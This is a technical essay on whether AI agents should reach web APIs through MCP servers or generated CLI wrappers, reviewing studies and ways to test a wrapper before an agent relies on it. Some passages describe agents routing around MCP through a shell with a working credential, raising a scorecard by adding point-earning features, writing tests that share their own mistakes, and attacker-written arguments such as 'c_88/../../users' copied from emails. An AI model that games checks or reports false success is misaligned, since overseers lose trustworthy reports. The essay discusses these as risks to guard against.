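An agent with access to an MCP server may still work without it. In an earlier experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, the agents had a working GitHub MCP server in all 21 runs but could also reach the repository in other ways. Only six runs used the MCP tools alone. Others used the shell, combined the two, or sent HTTP requests directly to GitHub's API. The published counts for these groups add up to 25 rather than 21, so the exact split is uncertain. Instructing the agents to use the MCP tools made little difference.

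For the main experiment, the researchers removed the credentials that made the other routes possible. Every CLI run with a record of its tool calls then stayed on the command line. The MCP runs were still mixed. Of the 17 with such a record, 11 used only MCP tools, three Codex runs also used shell commands, and two runs never called an MCP tool.

A benchmark that doesn't record which calls the agent made can therefore attribute shell work to MCP. If the agent finishes the task through the shell and never uses the MCP tool catalogue in its input, the result will probably understate MCP's overhead. Attaching an MCP server with a few harmless tools also won't confine an agent that has a shell and a working credential.

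### When the tools don't cover the task

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) reports the strongest result for the command line on success rates. The paper compares agents on 729 tasks in ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (accounts and stock). Across four models, agents with a terminal completed 72.7% to 78.7% of the tasks, while agents with MCP tools completed 32.9% to 39.2%.

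Most of that gap comes from missing tools. The ServiceNow MCP server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks had no suitable tool. For example, one agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. Where a tool did exist, it often exposed only a few of the fields that the API accepts. On the 444 tasks that the MCP tools could in principle handle, the success rates of agents using MCP rose to between 51.6% and 60.0%, still well below the terminal's 72.7% to 78.8%.

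To test whether the terminal itself mattered, Bechard and colleagues gave two models a single tool that could send any request to the API, but no shell or files.

| Access | Sonnet 4.6: success, cost per task | Opus 4.6: success, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Terminal | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 |

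The general tool did as well as the terminal, within the margin of error, and cost much less. So the terminal's advantage came from being able to send any request, which an MCP server could also offer. The ERPNext server had only seven tools, but they could create, read and update any kind of record, and MCP agents did better on ERPNext than on the other two systems.

This experiment didn't test CLI wrappers. In the ServiceNow runs that Bechard and colleagues examined most closely, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls were `curl` commands sent directly to the API. A wrapper with a few fixed commands could limit an agent as much as the MCP server did. That is a reason to compile a command for every operation, with a flag for every field, even if a short list of hand-picked commands is easier to use. GitHub's `gh` avoids this limit with a general command, `gh api`, that sends any request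 the user specifies. Adding a similar command to `ledger` would fill any gaps, but it would also let the agent perform every operation that the credential permits.

### The same operations in two forms

In the enterprise comparison, the terminal agents could do things that the MCP agents couldn't, so it didn't isolate the effect of the interface. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) made the same operations available through both interfaces in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). In each environment, the model received the same list of operations either as MCP-style tools or as commands for an invented CLI called `bench`. Software translated the model's answer into the same action either way. The model, the task and the step limits also stayed the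 same.

The interface still affected scores, but neither one was consistently better. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 on ALFWorld with MCP and 56.7 with the CLI, but on WebShop it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with the CLI. Across the six models and three environments, the CLI scored higher in ten combinations and MCP in eight. Many of the gaps are only a few points, on sets of 100 or 134 tasks, so they could easily be noise, though the 36.6-point gap on ALFWorld is much less likely to be.

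Some failures came from how calls are written. In one WebShop run, the model searched for men's dress shirts and put the phrase in single quotation marks, so the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early and the command failed. The agent corrected the command but later ran out of steps, while the MCP agent finished the task. An agent using `ledger` could make the same mistake with a customer called O'Brien. MCP calls can also be malformed, as in an ALFWorld run where the model chose a valid action but left out the field for its arguments.

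Shi and colleagues also tested a way to repair such failures. After an error, the model commits to an action in a neutral format, then writes the command or tool call for it. If that fails, the model gets at most one chance to correct the wording without changing the action, before the ordinary retry rules apply again. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised the score in all six combinations of environment and interface, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. The model had therefore lost some points because it failed to express actions that it could choose correctly.

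Matching the operations isolates the effect of the notation, but it also removes most of what people like about a CLI. There was no real shell, so the agents couldn't use pipes. By design, the model received a description of the available commands at every turn, just as it did with MCP, so the study can't show whether a CLI saves tokens in normal use. For Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, the average call used 4,460 tokens with the CLI and 4,500 with MCP.

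Agents can also use typed tools alongside a shell. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents that had only a shell with agents that also had simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. The shell could already do everything these tools did. Average success rates were similar, but agents with the added tools were more consistent. For the weakest of the three models, the estimated chance of solving a problem nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The two stronger models gained one to three percentage points. Such consistency would matter a lot to anyone using `ledger` to run the same job every night, but the tasks were bug fixes in code repositories, so the result may not apply to web services.

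### A wrapper the model has never seen

The argument from familiarity is weaker for a newly written wrapper like `ledger`, which the model can't have seen in training. The model still knows how command-line programs usually work, including that `--help` lists the options.

A search found no studies of agents using newly generated CLIs on live services. The closest evidence comes from the `bench` command in the study by Shi and colleagues, since no model could have learned that command in training. Agents often used it about as well as they used the MCP tools, which suggests that an unfamiliar CLI needn't be a handicap when the model has a full description of it. But those agents never had to find the right help page, and the operations were much simpler than those of an accounting service.

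The enterprise experiment offers some indirect evidence about the effect of familiarity with an API. Bechard and colleagues let terminal agents save notes from one task and read them in later ones. The success rate rose by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, the least common of the three systems, but by only 1.6 points on GitLab. The agents wrote 25 note files about ERPNext and two about GitLab, apparently because the model already knew GitLab's API well. On ServiceNow, the notes reduced the average cost of a task from $0.78 to $0.44. These figures come from one pass through the tasks with one model, so their exact size is uncertain.

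The notes mainly recorded what the agents had learned by trial and error, such as which values a field accepts. According to one note, setting `so_required` to 1 in ERPNext allows invoices without a sales order, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. A generated wrapper could include such warnings in its help text or skill file, but only if the generator had discovered them. A compiler that copies field names from a specification would reproduce the misleading name.

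*tok* (2026) examines how much documentation an agent needs for a new text notation for business processes. It compares a setup that has a reference page and error messages from a checker with one that also has a skill document and tools. The same comparison would be useful for `ledger`.

Without such evidence, the firm from the earlier example could run its ten most common tasks several times each through both the CLI and the MCP server that the Printing Press generates, using the same harness and model. It would need to use a test account, remove the credential for the interface not in use, and check the resulting records instead of relying on the agent's report. The test may be unnecessary if the agent has no shell or the harness can't load MCP descriptions on demand.

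## How faithfully do generated wrappers reproduce the API?

The best evidence on whether generated wrappers send the right requests comes from MCP servers rather than CLIs. In *From REST to MCP* (first posted in July 2025 and revised in 2026), Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues compared official MCP servers with the APIs behind them. They then generated new servers from OpenAPI specifications and tried them on the live services.

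Their findings on requests, addresses and logins should carry over to CLIs, because a CLI needs the same correct address, method, parameters and credential as an MCP server. A generator can take these details for both from one specification, as the Printing Press does, so a wrong address in the specification for `ledger` will make both fail in the same way. The findings on how many tools a model can choose between may not carry over, because a model can read a CLI's help text one command at a time.

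### What developers leave out

Mastouri and colleagues were able to list the tools of 114 servers from the official catalogue of MCP servers as of July 2025. Of these, 101 (88.6%) relied wholly or partly on the vendor's REST API, a common kind of web API where addresses stand for resources and HTTP methods for actions. Of the 87 that relied on it wholly, 80 did little more than pass on requests and responses. Most official MCP servers are therefore thin wrappers that a compiler could write.

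But their developers usually wrap only a small part of the API. Among the 42 servers whose tools the researchers could compare with the vendor's OpenAPI specification, the median server offered 19% of the vendor's operations. The median fell from 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations to 6% for those with more than 300.

They were also much more likely to include reads than deletions:

| Operations (by HTTP method) | Number | Share offered, all APIs pooled | Average share per API |
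|---|---|---|---|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 | 19.4% | 38% |
| Create or change (POST, PUT, PATCH) | 2,679 | 10.9% | 28% |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 | 6.6% | 20% |

When every operation counts equally, developers included reads about three times as often as deletions, but the largest APIs dominate that figure. When each API counts equally, the ratio falls to about two, and deletions are still included least often. These figures are approximate because GPT-4.1 matched most of the tools to operations. On a test set, it chose exactly the same operations as the researchers for 78% of tools. Developers also left out at least 94% of the operations for managing logins, permissions, users and settings.

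A compiler would instead write commands for all 867 DELETE operations in these 42 specifications, where the developers had included about 57. The true number of deletions is probably higher, because not every deletion uses the DELETE method. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) lists 174 operations for the chat service Slack, all using GET or POST. Deleting a Slack message is a POST request, so counting by method would classify it as creating or changing something.

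Mastouri and colleagues describe the pattern as deliberate curation, but they inferred this from the code and didn't ask the developers for their reasons. A developer might leave out a delete operation because it is dangerous or because few users need it. Either way, an agent limited to the tools the developer included can do less damage, and automatically generating a tool for every operation removes that protection.

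The researchers also built a filter that imitates the developers' choices. It gives each operation one or more labels, such as "destructive", "deprecated" or "user management", and drops the operation if all its labels belong to categories that developers rarely include. It removed 18% of 8,890 operations across 77 APIs. The filter was meant to shorten the list of tools and shouldn't be treated as a safety measure. It would keep a deletion that also has a billing label, so a command like `ledger invoices delete` could well survive.

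### Generating a server from the specification alone

For the generation experiment, Mastouri and colleagues wrote AutoMCP, a compiler that makes one tool for every operation in an API specification. They ran it on 77 APIs, ranging from a search service with one operation to GitHub with 1,114.

The researchers then tested 2,190 of the generated tools. If an API had at most 20 operations, they tried to test them all. For larger APIs, they picked operations from each group of resources to cover different HTTP methods, authentication schemes and kinds of parameter. They left out operations that required a paid subscription or an account they couldn't get. Claude made the calls, but the researchers told it which tool to use and gave it valid values, so the results mostly reflect the generated servers rather than Claude's judgement.

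A call counted as a success only if the tool loaded, the API returned a success code and the intended effect was visible. After a write, this meant sending another request to check the service's records.

Of the 2,190 tools, 1,666 (76%) worked. For 59 of the 77 APIs, every sampled tool worked, which suggests that a compiler can often produce a usable wrapper without hand-written integration code. The test was fairly easy, because each tool only had to handle a simple request with sensible values. A tool could pass even if it returned only the first page of invoices or mislabelled cents as dollars. The 76% is therefore closer to the share of operations that the generated servers could reach than to the share they handled correctly in every situation.

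### Five defects in the specifications

The researchers traced all 524 failures to five kinds of defect in the specifications. In the fragments below, a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add.

Missing or wrong login schemes affected eight APIs and 416 sampled tools. Apaleo, which makes hotel software, uses OAuth 2.0, a login standard in which a program exchanges the user's approval for a token. Its specification included the address where the user gives approval but not the one that issues the token:

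```diff
 authorizationCode:
   authorizationUrl: https://identity.[..]/authorize
+  tokenUrl: https://identity.[..]/connect/token
```

Bad base addresses affected seven APIs and 149 tools. The payroll company ADP had published a template without filling it in:

```diff
 servers:
-  - url: '{{service-root}}'
+  - url: 'https://api.adp.com'
```

A programmer would notice the placeholder and look up the address. A simple compiler copies it into every request.

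In five APIs, affecting 121 tools, the server required a header or a token prefix that the specification didn't mention. For example, the note-taking service Notion expects each request to state which version of the API it uses. The requirement appeared only in documentation written for people. A corrected specification would declare the header roughly like this:

```diff
 parameters:
+  - name: Notion-Version
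+    in: header
+    required: true
+    schema: {type: string}
```

Wrong parameter types caused only four failures, all in GitLab's API. The specification required a whole number for a project's identifier, but the live service treats it as text:

```diff
 - name: id
   schema:
-    type: integer
+    type: string
```

Finally, the specifications of two APIs marked some operations as public when the server actually required a login. This affected 24 tools. In OpenAPI, an empty `security` list on one operation overrides the login requirement for the whole API, so the generated tool sends no credential:

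```diff
 /v1/pages/{page_id}:
   get:
     summary: Retrieve a page
-    security: []
```

The counts add up to more than 524 because some APIs had several defects.

### How one defect disables a whole API

Most of these defects affect every request. If a specification has no login scheme, none of the generated tools will send a credential, even if the individual operations are described accurately. For 15 of the 18 APIs with failures, none of the sampled tools worked.

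The largest cases were GitHub and the payments company Stripe, whose specifications both had a login defect. At first, none of Stripe's 151 sampled tools or GitHub's 81 worked, but all of them did after the researchers' repair program corrected the specifications.

The overall success rate depends heavily on which APIs are in the sample and how many operations each contributes. Stripe and GitHub account for 232 of the 524 failures, and without them the rate would have been 85%. The overall failure rate of about a quarter is a poor estimate for a single service's wrapper, because usually either all of an API's sampled tools worked or none did. Even one read-only call would therefore expose many of these defects.

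### Repairing the specification

The repair program, SpecFix, compares a specification with the vendor's online documentation. It uses six fixed rules to look for login, address and header defects. One rule applies when the documentation mentions a login but the specification declares none. GPT-4.1 then checks whether the defect is real and, if so, writes the smallest correction it can. An ordinary program inserts the correction into the specification.

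Sixteen of the APIs had a total of 20 such defects. SpecFix found 19 and raised one false alarm. Sixteen of its 19 patches for real defects were correct, and 11 APIs recovered completely. But fixing most of an API's defects may not make any of its tools work. The specification for Clarifai, an AI company, had all three kinds of defect. SpecFix corrected the login and the address but missed the header, and all 73 sampled tools still failed.

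Mastouri and colleagues report that 2,063 of the 2,190 tools (94.2%) worked after repair, but their results for the individual APIs add up to 2,054 (93.8%). SpecFix also broke ten working tools by adding a login requirement to operations that were public or needed a login only under certain conditions. The lower total doesn't seem to subtract these ten, which would reduce it to 2,044 (93.3%). All three figures are a large improvement on 76%.

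Only three patches were incorrect, but their errors are worrying. For two APIs, GPT-4.1 filled in `https://api.example.com` because the documentation contained no usable address. For the third, it replaced the custom identity header the API expected with a standard bearer token.

A plausible wrong patch can be worse than no patch because it hides the gap. Anyone who sees `{{service-root}}` in a failed request can tell that the address is missing. `https://api.example.com` is well-formed, so the specification looks complete. It also passes the SpecFix rule that caught the original defect, which checks for missing or malformed addresses. A second run could report that the address is fine while every call still fails, and the user may blame the network or the vendor.

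A wrong guess could also do more harm than a failed call. The domain example.com is reserved for documentation, but a model could instead guess a domain that belongs to a stranger, and the wrapper would then send that stranger the user's token. If the wrapper uses the wrong login scheme, the server may reject a valid credential. The user might then create one with wider permissions, which wouldn't fix the problem and would let the agent do more once somebody corrected the login scheme. When the documentation doesn't give the domain or login scheme, a repair program should leave it blank and ask the user.

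### When a model writes the request itself

A compiler depends on the specification, but a coding agent can also write requests from memory or documentation. In 2025, Maninger and colleagues used WAPIIBench to test how well models remember web APIs. The benchmark has 395 tasks, one for each operation in the APIs of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models received a description of each task but no documentation.

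GPT-4o wrote 60% of the requests correctly, and the best open model, Code Llama 70B, wrote 30%. When given the method and address, GPT-4o reached 77% and the best open model 40%. Among the open models that produced runnable code, 14% to 39% of addresses didn't exist in the API. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current coding agent would perform, but they show the danger of letting a model rely on memory. The requests often had the right general form but contained an invented address or parameter.

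*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies on models of similar age. One was to search the specification and add descriptions of five likely operations to the model's input. On the original tasks, this raised the average share of correct requests from 13% to 22% and reduced invented operations by 82%. However, the models also started adding parameters that the task didn't call for, such as Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes responses easier for people to read. The description of every Asana operation includes `opt_pretty`, which is apparently why the models used it.

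The other remedy, constrained decoding, checks each possible next piece of text against the specification and blocks any that would break its rules. This eliminated invented addresses, methods and parameters. But a request can follow the specification and still do the wrong thing, and on average only 28% of requests were correct. The best result from combining the two remedies was 67%.

A compiled CLI gives a similar guarantee without special control over the model. `ledger` won't have a command for an operation missing from its specification, but an agent can still choose the wrong command or pass the wrong customer number. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the specification. If the specification omits a login header that the server needs, strict enforcement could prevent the model from adding it, even if the model would otherwise have done so.

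For *SCCGBench*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,135 functions from GitHub projects that call services through RapidAPI, a marketplace for web APIs, and used 612 of them for testing. They gave the models a short description of each function's purpose. A program then intercepted each generated request and checked whether its server, path and method matched the original.

The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched the original code in only 3.76% of cases, but this figure understates how well the models did. For example, one task asked only for the current weather for a location. The model called OpenWeatherMap's own API, a reasonable choice, but the original code used a different service on RapidAPI. Across the six models, 69.8% of attempts went to the wrong server, and some of those requests might have done what the description asked.

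When the researchers supplied the correct documentation, three older open models matched the original in 89% to 91% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 76% to 82%. With documentation found by automatic search, the four models matched it in only 19% to 28%. The difference supports giving an agent time to find the right documentation before it writes a wrapper, as the Printing Press does. Even with the right documentation, some requests went to the wrong operation, and the match rates don't take parameters into account.

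The models also differed in whether they prepared for errors. With the correct documentation but no instructions about errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually checked the status code and handled exceptions, while the three older models almost never did both. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked for both, every matching request included them. They measured only whether the checks were present, not whether the code responded sensibly to errors, but the result is a good reason to ask for these checks in a generator's instructions.

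None of these benchmarks let the models run their code, read any errors and try again. A coding agent can do that, so it should do better, especially on a service that returns clear errors. Running the code helps less when the server accepts a mistaken request.

### Names, descriptions and false success messages

A command may send a correct request but have a description that misleads the agent. Mastouri and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues in which 97.1% of 856 MCP tools had at least one flaw in their descriptions, and 56% didn't state their purpose clearly. Many of the flaws are probably minor, since the study's definition of a flaw covers nearly every tool.

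*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) provides better evidence that some flaws in tool descriptions matter. It reports repeated tool names in 73% of cases and thousands of descriptions that give a parameter the wrong meaning or leave out what the tool returns. In an experiment that altered descriptions, problems with functionality and accuracy had the largest effects on which tools models selected, at 11.6% and 8.8%. When several servers could do the same job, models chose the one with a standard-compliant description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

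Competition between servers matters less to a firm with only one accounting tool, but a wrongly described parameter could cause trouble in any wrapper. For example, if the help text for `ledger invoices list --since` described it as filtering by due date when the API filters by issue date, an agent could use the option as described and still miss overdue invoices. An agent that writes its own help text could make this mistake even if the specification is right.

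Wrappers can also go wrong after the API has responded. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies reported problems, including seven mismatches in the structure or format of data, such as incorrect field names, and 16 problems with how servers register their tools, such as errors in names and parameter definitions. These counts don't measure how common each fault is in working servers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a more dangerous fault, in which the server reports success although the tool has failed. A CLI has the same fault if it exits with code 0 after the API rejects a request. The researchers in the generation experiment could detect this because they checked for the intended effect, but a test that checked only the exit code would record a success.

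## How can a generated wrapper be checked before an agent relies on it?

A wrapper's exit code only repeats the wrapper's own verdict, so a useful check has to compare the output with something the wrapper didn't produce. Suppose that the accounting firm now has 240 invoices and that the service sends at most 100 per request. `ledger invoices list --limit 100` gets this response:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

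{"invoices": [ ...100 invoices... ], "total": 240, "next_page": "p2"}
```

`ledger` prints the invoices, drops the last two fields and exits with code 0. An agent that adds up the year's sales from this list will leave out 140 invoices.

Some established CLIs also return only part of a list unless the user asks for more. Google's Workspace CLI fetches only the first page unless the user sets the `--page-all` flag, and even then it stops after ten pages by default, according to its documentation on Mintlify. Qlik, a data analytics company, warns that its CLI may return only a subset if the user sets no limit. The CLI for Amazon's cloud services instead fetches the whole list by default. In an example from AWS, it makes four calls to list 3,500 stored objects and prints them all. Because an agent can't rely on either convention, CLI Agent Spec, a guide to designing CLIs for agents, recommends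 that every list show the total, the number returned and whether the output is truncated.

### Checks on the code alone

The easiest check is to compile the program. The compiler will reject a call to a function that doesn't exist or text where a number is required. It won't detect a misspelled web address, because the address is text in quotation marks. It also won't detect that a program fetches only one page of results when there are more, because the code is still valid.

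Static analysis examines the code without running it. It can find a flag that no part of the program reads, or a function that nothing calls. The broken `ledger` has neither problem, since its `--page` flag works if the caller knows to request page `p2`. A custom rule could flag every list command that receives a `next_page` field and never uses it, but someone would have to anticipate that mistake first.

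A program can also compare each command's address, method, parameters and login with the specification. This will catch an address that a coding agent invented, but not defects in the specification itself, because the wrapper will match those. In the example, the request is correct and the specification has no rule about fetching further pages, so the comparison finds no fault.

### Mock servers and generated inputs

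A mock server stands in for the real service and returns prepared responses. It lets a tester see what `ledger` does after a 429 or a broken connection without causing either on the live service. Mocks generated from a specification often return one short example response, so `ledger` would pass the test by printing the two or three invoices in that example.

Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) describes Schemathesis, a tool that derives both the inputs and many of the rules from an API's specification. It can check that a response has a declared status code and the declared fields, that the service rejects malformed requests, and that a GET fails after a successful DELETE of the same resource.

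RESTler, by Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, focuses on sequences of requests. If creating a customer returns an identifier and another operation needs a customer identifier, RESTler sends the two requests in that order. It can try every compatible request after every existing sequence, or use a faster search that adds each request to at most one sequence. *REST-ler* (2018), the first paper on the tool, reports several new bugs in GitLab. According to *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021), RESTler treats a status code of 500 or above as a possible bug. It therefore misses wrong answers returned with a status code of 200.

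Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo ran eight such tools on 16 open-source services. Their own tool, Schemathesis, found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many distinct defects as the next best tool on each service. They warn that real specifications often permit requests that the service can't handle, so a person still has to decide whether the service or the specification is wrong. Newer tools extend the approach. *WuppieFuzz* (2025) can choose new requests based on which code earlier ones reached, and *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) adds tests for two kinds of security flaw.

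All of these tools test the service and never run `ledger`. They can still expose errors in the specification before a compiler copies them into the wrapper. But they deliberately send strange requests and may create and delete records, so they belong on a test system whose owner has agreed to the tests.

A tester can apply the same idea to the wrapper by varying the number of invoices in a mock that sends pages of 100:

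```
for N in 0, 1, 99, 100, 101, 240:
    put N invoices in the mock
    run ledger invoices list --json
    require N different invoices in the output
```

The broken `ledger` passes with up to 100 results and fails at 101. This test needs no credential and takes seconds, but it depends on the mock splitting results into pages as the real service does. If the wrapper and the mock are based on the same misunderstanding, the test will pass even though the wrapper is wrong.

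### Live calls and row counts

A live call with a read-only token exposes defects that a mock can't, including the address, login and header errors that caused nearly all the failures in the generation experiment by Mastouri and colleagues. In this check, `ledger` prints 100 real invoices from familiar customers, so the output looks correct at a glance.

Even when the wrapper is sound, a plausible response is weak evidence that the API did what was asked. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with status 200, in one case 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs whose page-size handling they could test responded to a request for too large a page with fewer records and no error.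 Three APIs dropped a filter when its value contained a typo.

An API can also fail in the opposite way. *SilentProbe* (2026) lists the job-type values that one commercial API accepts. `part_time` works, but `internship` and `freelance` return no rows, again with status 200. A live test will reveal this only if it uses one of the values that fail.

Dip and colleagues propose checks that should hold for any correct API, which makes them useful for testing a wrapper too. The number of rows in a complete list must equal the total that the server reports. For `ledger`, the tester can get that total without going through the wrapper:

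```
$ ledger invoices list --limit 100 --json | jq '.invoices | length'
100
$ curl -s -H "Authorization: Bearer $LEDGER_TOKEN" \
    "https://api.ledger.example/v1/invoices?limit=1" | jq '.total'
240
```

If the wrapper returns fewer invoices than the total the API reports, it has missed some pages. The test account must have more than one page of invoices, because if it had only 60 and they fit on one page, both numbers would be 60 even if the wrapper fetched only the first page. If the API reports no total, the tester can follow the pages with a separate script or get the number from the service's website.

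A list can have the right count and still be wrong. Suppose a developer adds a loop to `ledger` that mistakenly fetches the first page twice and skips the second. It then prints 100, 100 and 40 invoices, which add up to the expected 240, but 100 are duplicates and 100 are missing. Dip and colleagues therefore also check that no record repeats and that every record satisfies the filter.

They test a filter by checking that the records that match a condition and those that don't add up to the whole. The firm could adapt this by adding up the server's totals for draft, open, overdue and paid invoices, which should come to 240. If the server ignored the filter, each total would be 240 and the sum would be 960. A simpler test swaps one filter value for another and flags the filter if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of the 28 ignored filters that Dip and colleagues found.

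Of 84 documented operations in 13 APIs, only 61 allowed an exact check of this sort. Some services only estimate their totals, and a record that arrives between two requests changes the count. Filtering on a field with missing values can also make the sum come out wrong. Dip and colleagues tried the sum on only 25 live queries, and it held for all of them. They also list checks for overlapping pages and for writes, but did not test them.

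### Writing a record and reading it back

Write commands can fail in ways that testing read commands won't reveal. The wrapper might leave out a field, or the server might accept a request and never carry it out. In a test account, the tester can create an invoice with a distinctive customer name and an amount of 18.40, fetch it, and compare every field with what was sent. The comparison also shows whether the service counts in cents. The tester can then change one field and check that the others stayed the same, which catches a PUT request that clears any fields the command didn't include.

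The test should read the record back through a different route from the one used to write it. If `ledger` wrongly multiplies amounts by 100 when it writes and divides them by 100 when it reads, the two errors cancel out and only the website shows the wrong amount. A test account also may not reproduce everything that happens in the real one, such as the emails customers normally get when an invoice is created.

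This test could also miss the 240-invoice fault. Many services list the newest records first, so the new invoice would appear on the first page and the test would pass. If the service listed the oldest first, the invoice would be on page three and `ledger` would seem to have lost it.

| Check | Broken `ledger` | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Passes | Missing functions, wrong types |
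| Static analysis | Passes | Unused flags and code |
| Comparison with the specification | Passes | Invented addresses, wrong parameters |
| Mock with one page | Passes | Crashes, wrong exit codes |
| Schemathesis or RESTler | Never run | Services that crash or, with Schemathesis, contradict their specification |
| Live read-only call | Passes | Dead addresses, rejected credentials |
| Write one invoice, then list | Passes if newest first | Writes with no effect or wrong values |
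| Row count against the server's total | Fails, 100 of 240 | Missing or extra rows |

The order only roughly reflects how strong the checks are. For example, a live call to an account with 60 invoices would miss this fault, which a mock with 101 invoices would reveal.

### The Printing Press's own checks

The version 2.4.0 document on pkg.go.dev lists four checks: a scorecard, "dogfood", proof of behaviour and a live smoke test. The scorecard gives points for features and patterns in the code. The "dogfood" command mostly looks for unused flags, addresses missing from the specification and login mismatches, although in software slang the term means using one's own product. Another command, `verify`, runs every CLI command against the real API or a mock. The live smoke test tries read-only commands on the service.

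According to Remote OpenClaw's copy of the skill, the number of checks before live testing had grown to six by version 4. One tests the tool's main workflow, and two compare the written instructions with the finished program, which should catch a skill file that lists a command or flag the program doesn't have. If any check fails, the agent must fix the CLI before shipping it.

A live test follows, in a quick or a full version. The quick version has six parts, five of which must pass, and a failed login or sync fails the whole test. The full version tries every command, checks that JSON output is valid, and deliberately triggers errors. With the user's consent, it also creates an obviously fake record, looks for it in a later list, changes it, and checks the change. For tools that combine several services, a useful extra test checks that when one service rejects requests because of its rate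 limit, the CLI reports this instead of printing an empty list.

Under the current rule, in Tessl's copy of the project's skill file, a successful build and the `verify` pass rate are "structural signals, not correctness signals", so live tests are now compulsory. The rule is sound, but Remote OpenClaw's copy has an exception. If the API needs a key and the user has none, the agent records the reason and may still move the CLI into the user's library. The user sees a message that the CLI was checked only against exit codes and dry runs, but an agent that runs the CLI a month later may not see it.

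The broken `ledger` would probably pass the live tests too. The quick check requires that three to five list commands "return data, not empty", and 100 invoices satisfy that. The full version, as the skill describes it, doesn't compare the number of rows with a total. A user could easily compare it with the number in the tool's local copy, because the scorecard checks the `sync` command for page handling. If `ledger sync` stores 240 invoices and `ledger invoices list` prints 100, one of the two commands is wrong.

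The project also has an agent check samples of the output for implausible results. According to skills.sh's *printing-press-output-review*, this review targets mistakes that the fixed rules miss, such as a command that combines several sources and silently drops one. The agent might notice that a page of results is missing, or it might accept a list of exactly 100 invoices as complete. The review produces only warnings, so even a correct finding doesn't stop the release.

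### Points for features and tests by the same agent

In version 2.4.0, the scorecard has 100 points, split evenly between infrastructure and what the project calls domain correctness. Infrastructure includes features such as several output formats, a local cache and flags for agents. Domain correctness covers valid addresses, the right login format and complete synchronisation. A score of 85 is an A, while the later skill requires at least 65 to ship. A CLI could reach 65 with full marks for infrastructure and only 15 of the 50 points for correctness, although it would still have to pass the other checks.

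Scoring a tool on its features helps catch missing ones. If `ledger` has no `--json` flag, a scorecard will show that immediately, and the flag probably does help agents. But a score can't establish that the JSON contains all the invoices. The project acknowledges that searching the code for particular text doesn't test whether the code works. Its skill describes a recipe tool that scores an A but returns chilli when the user searches for brownies. Under the skill's rules, such a tool must not ship.

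An agent that has to raise a score can easily do so by adding the features that earn points. The project has rules against this and ranks scorecard improvements below matching the features of rival tools. That protects users from flags that exist only to earn points, but a long list of features is still little evidence that each one returns the right data.

A similar problem arises when the agent that wrote the code also writes its tests. If the agent wrongly assumes that one request returns every invoice, it will write a `list` command without a loop, a mock that returns everything at once and a test that expects that result. The test will pass even though the command is wrong, and adding more tests based on the same assumption won't reveal the error.

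The Printing Press guards against some of this. A fixed program chooses the live tests, records the exit codes and writes the acceptance file, which the skill forbids the agent from editing. This makes it harder for an agent to skip a failing command and report success. The skill also calls for separate reviews of the instructions, the output and the code. But a second agent that reads the same specification may well make the same assumption about pages, especially if it uses the same model.

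The expected answer should therefore come from an independent source. The firm's owner may know that there were 240 invoices last year, or can read the total on the website. Five or ten such facts would make a good test set for `ledger`, even if an agent writes the code that checks them. The set should cover a customer with an apostrophe in the name, an invoice in a foreign currency and a filter that should return nothing.

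### Credentials, arguments and destinations

A wrapper can return correct data and still leak the firm's credential. One way to test for this is to give `ledger` a fake token with a distinctive value, run every command against a mock API, and then search the output, log files and local database for that value. The test should include failed requests, because programs often print the whole request in an error message.

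The Printing Press's skill requires a similar search for exact secret values before it archives or publishes anything, and it strips login headers and cookies from traffic recordings. An exact search can still miss an encoded secret. HTTP Basic authentication, for example, joins the username and password and encodes them as one string, so a search for the password alone would miss it.

An agent may copy arguments from an email or web page that an attacker wrote, so the tester should check how the wrapper handles them. If `ledger` inserts a customer's identifier into the address unchecked, the identifier `c_88/../../users` could turn a request for that customer into a request for the list of users, and an empty identifier could turn it into a request about all customers. The danger is greater if the wrapper passes an argument to a shell or inserts it into a database query, because the argument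 could then contain a command. The tester can run the wrapper with such values against a mock and inspect the requests that arrive, which is more reliable than reading what `--dry-run` prints.

The tester can run the wrapper on a machine that is allowed to connect only to `api.ledger.example` and log any attempt to connect elsewhere. Such an attempt might be a harmless update check or a request to a domain that a model guessed. The mock should also reply once with a redirect to another server, to see whether the wrapper sends the token there. A program can behave well during a test and differently later, so the tester should also search the code for addresses and for commands that start other programs.

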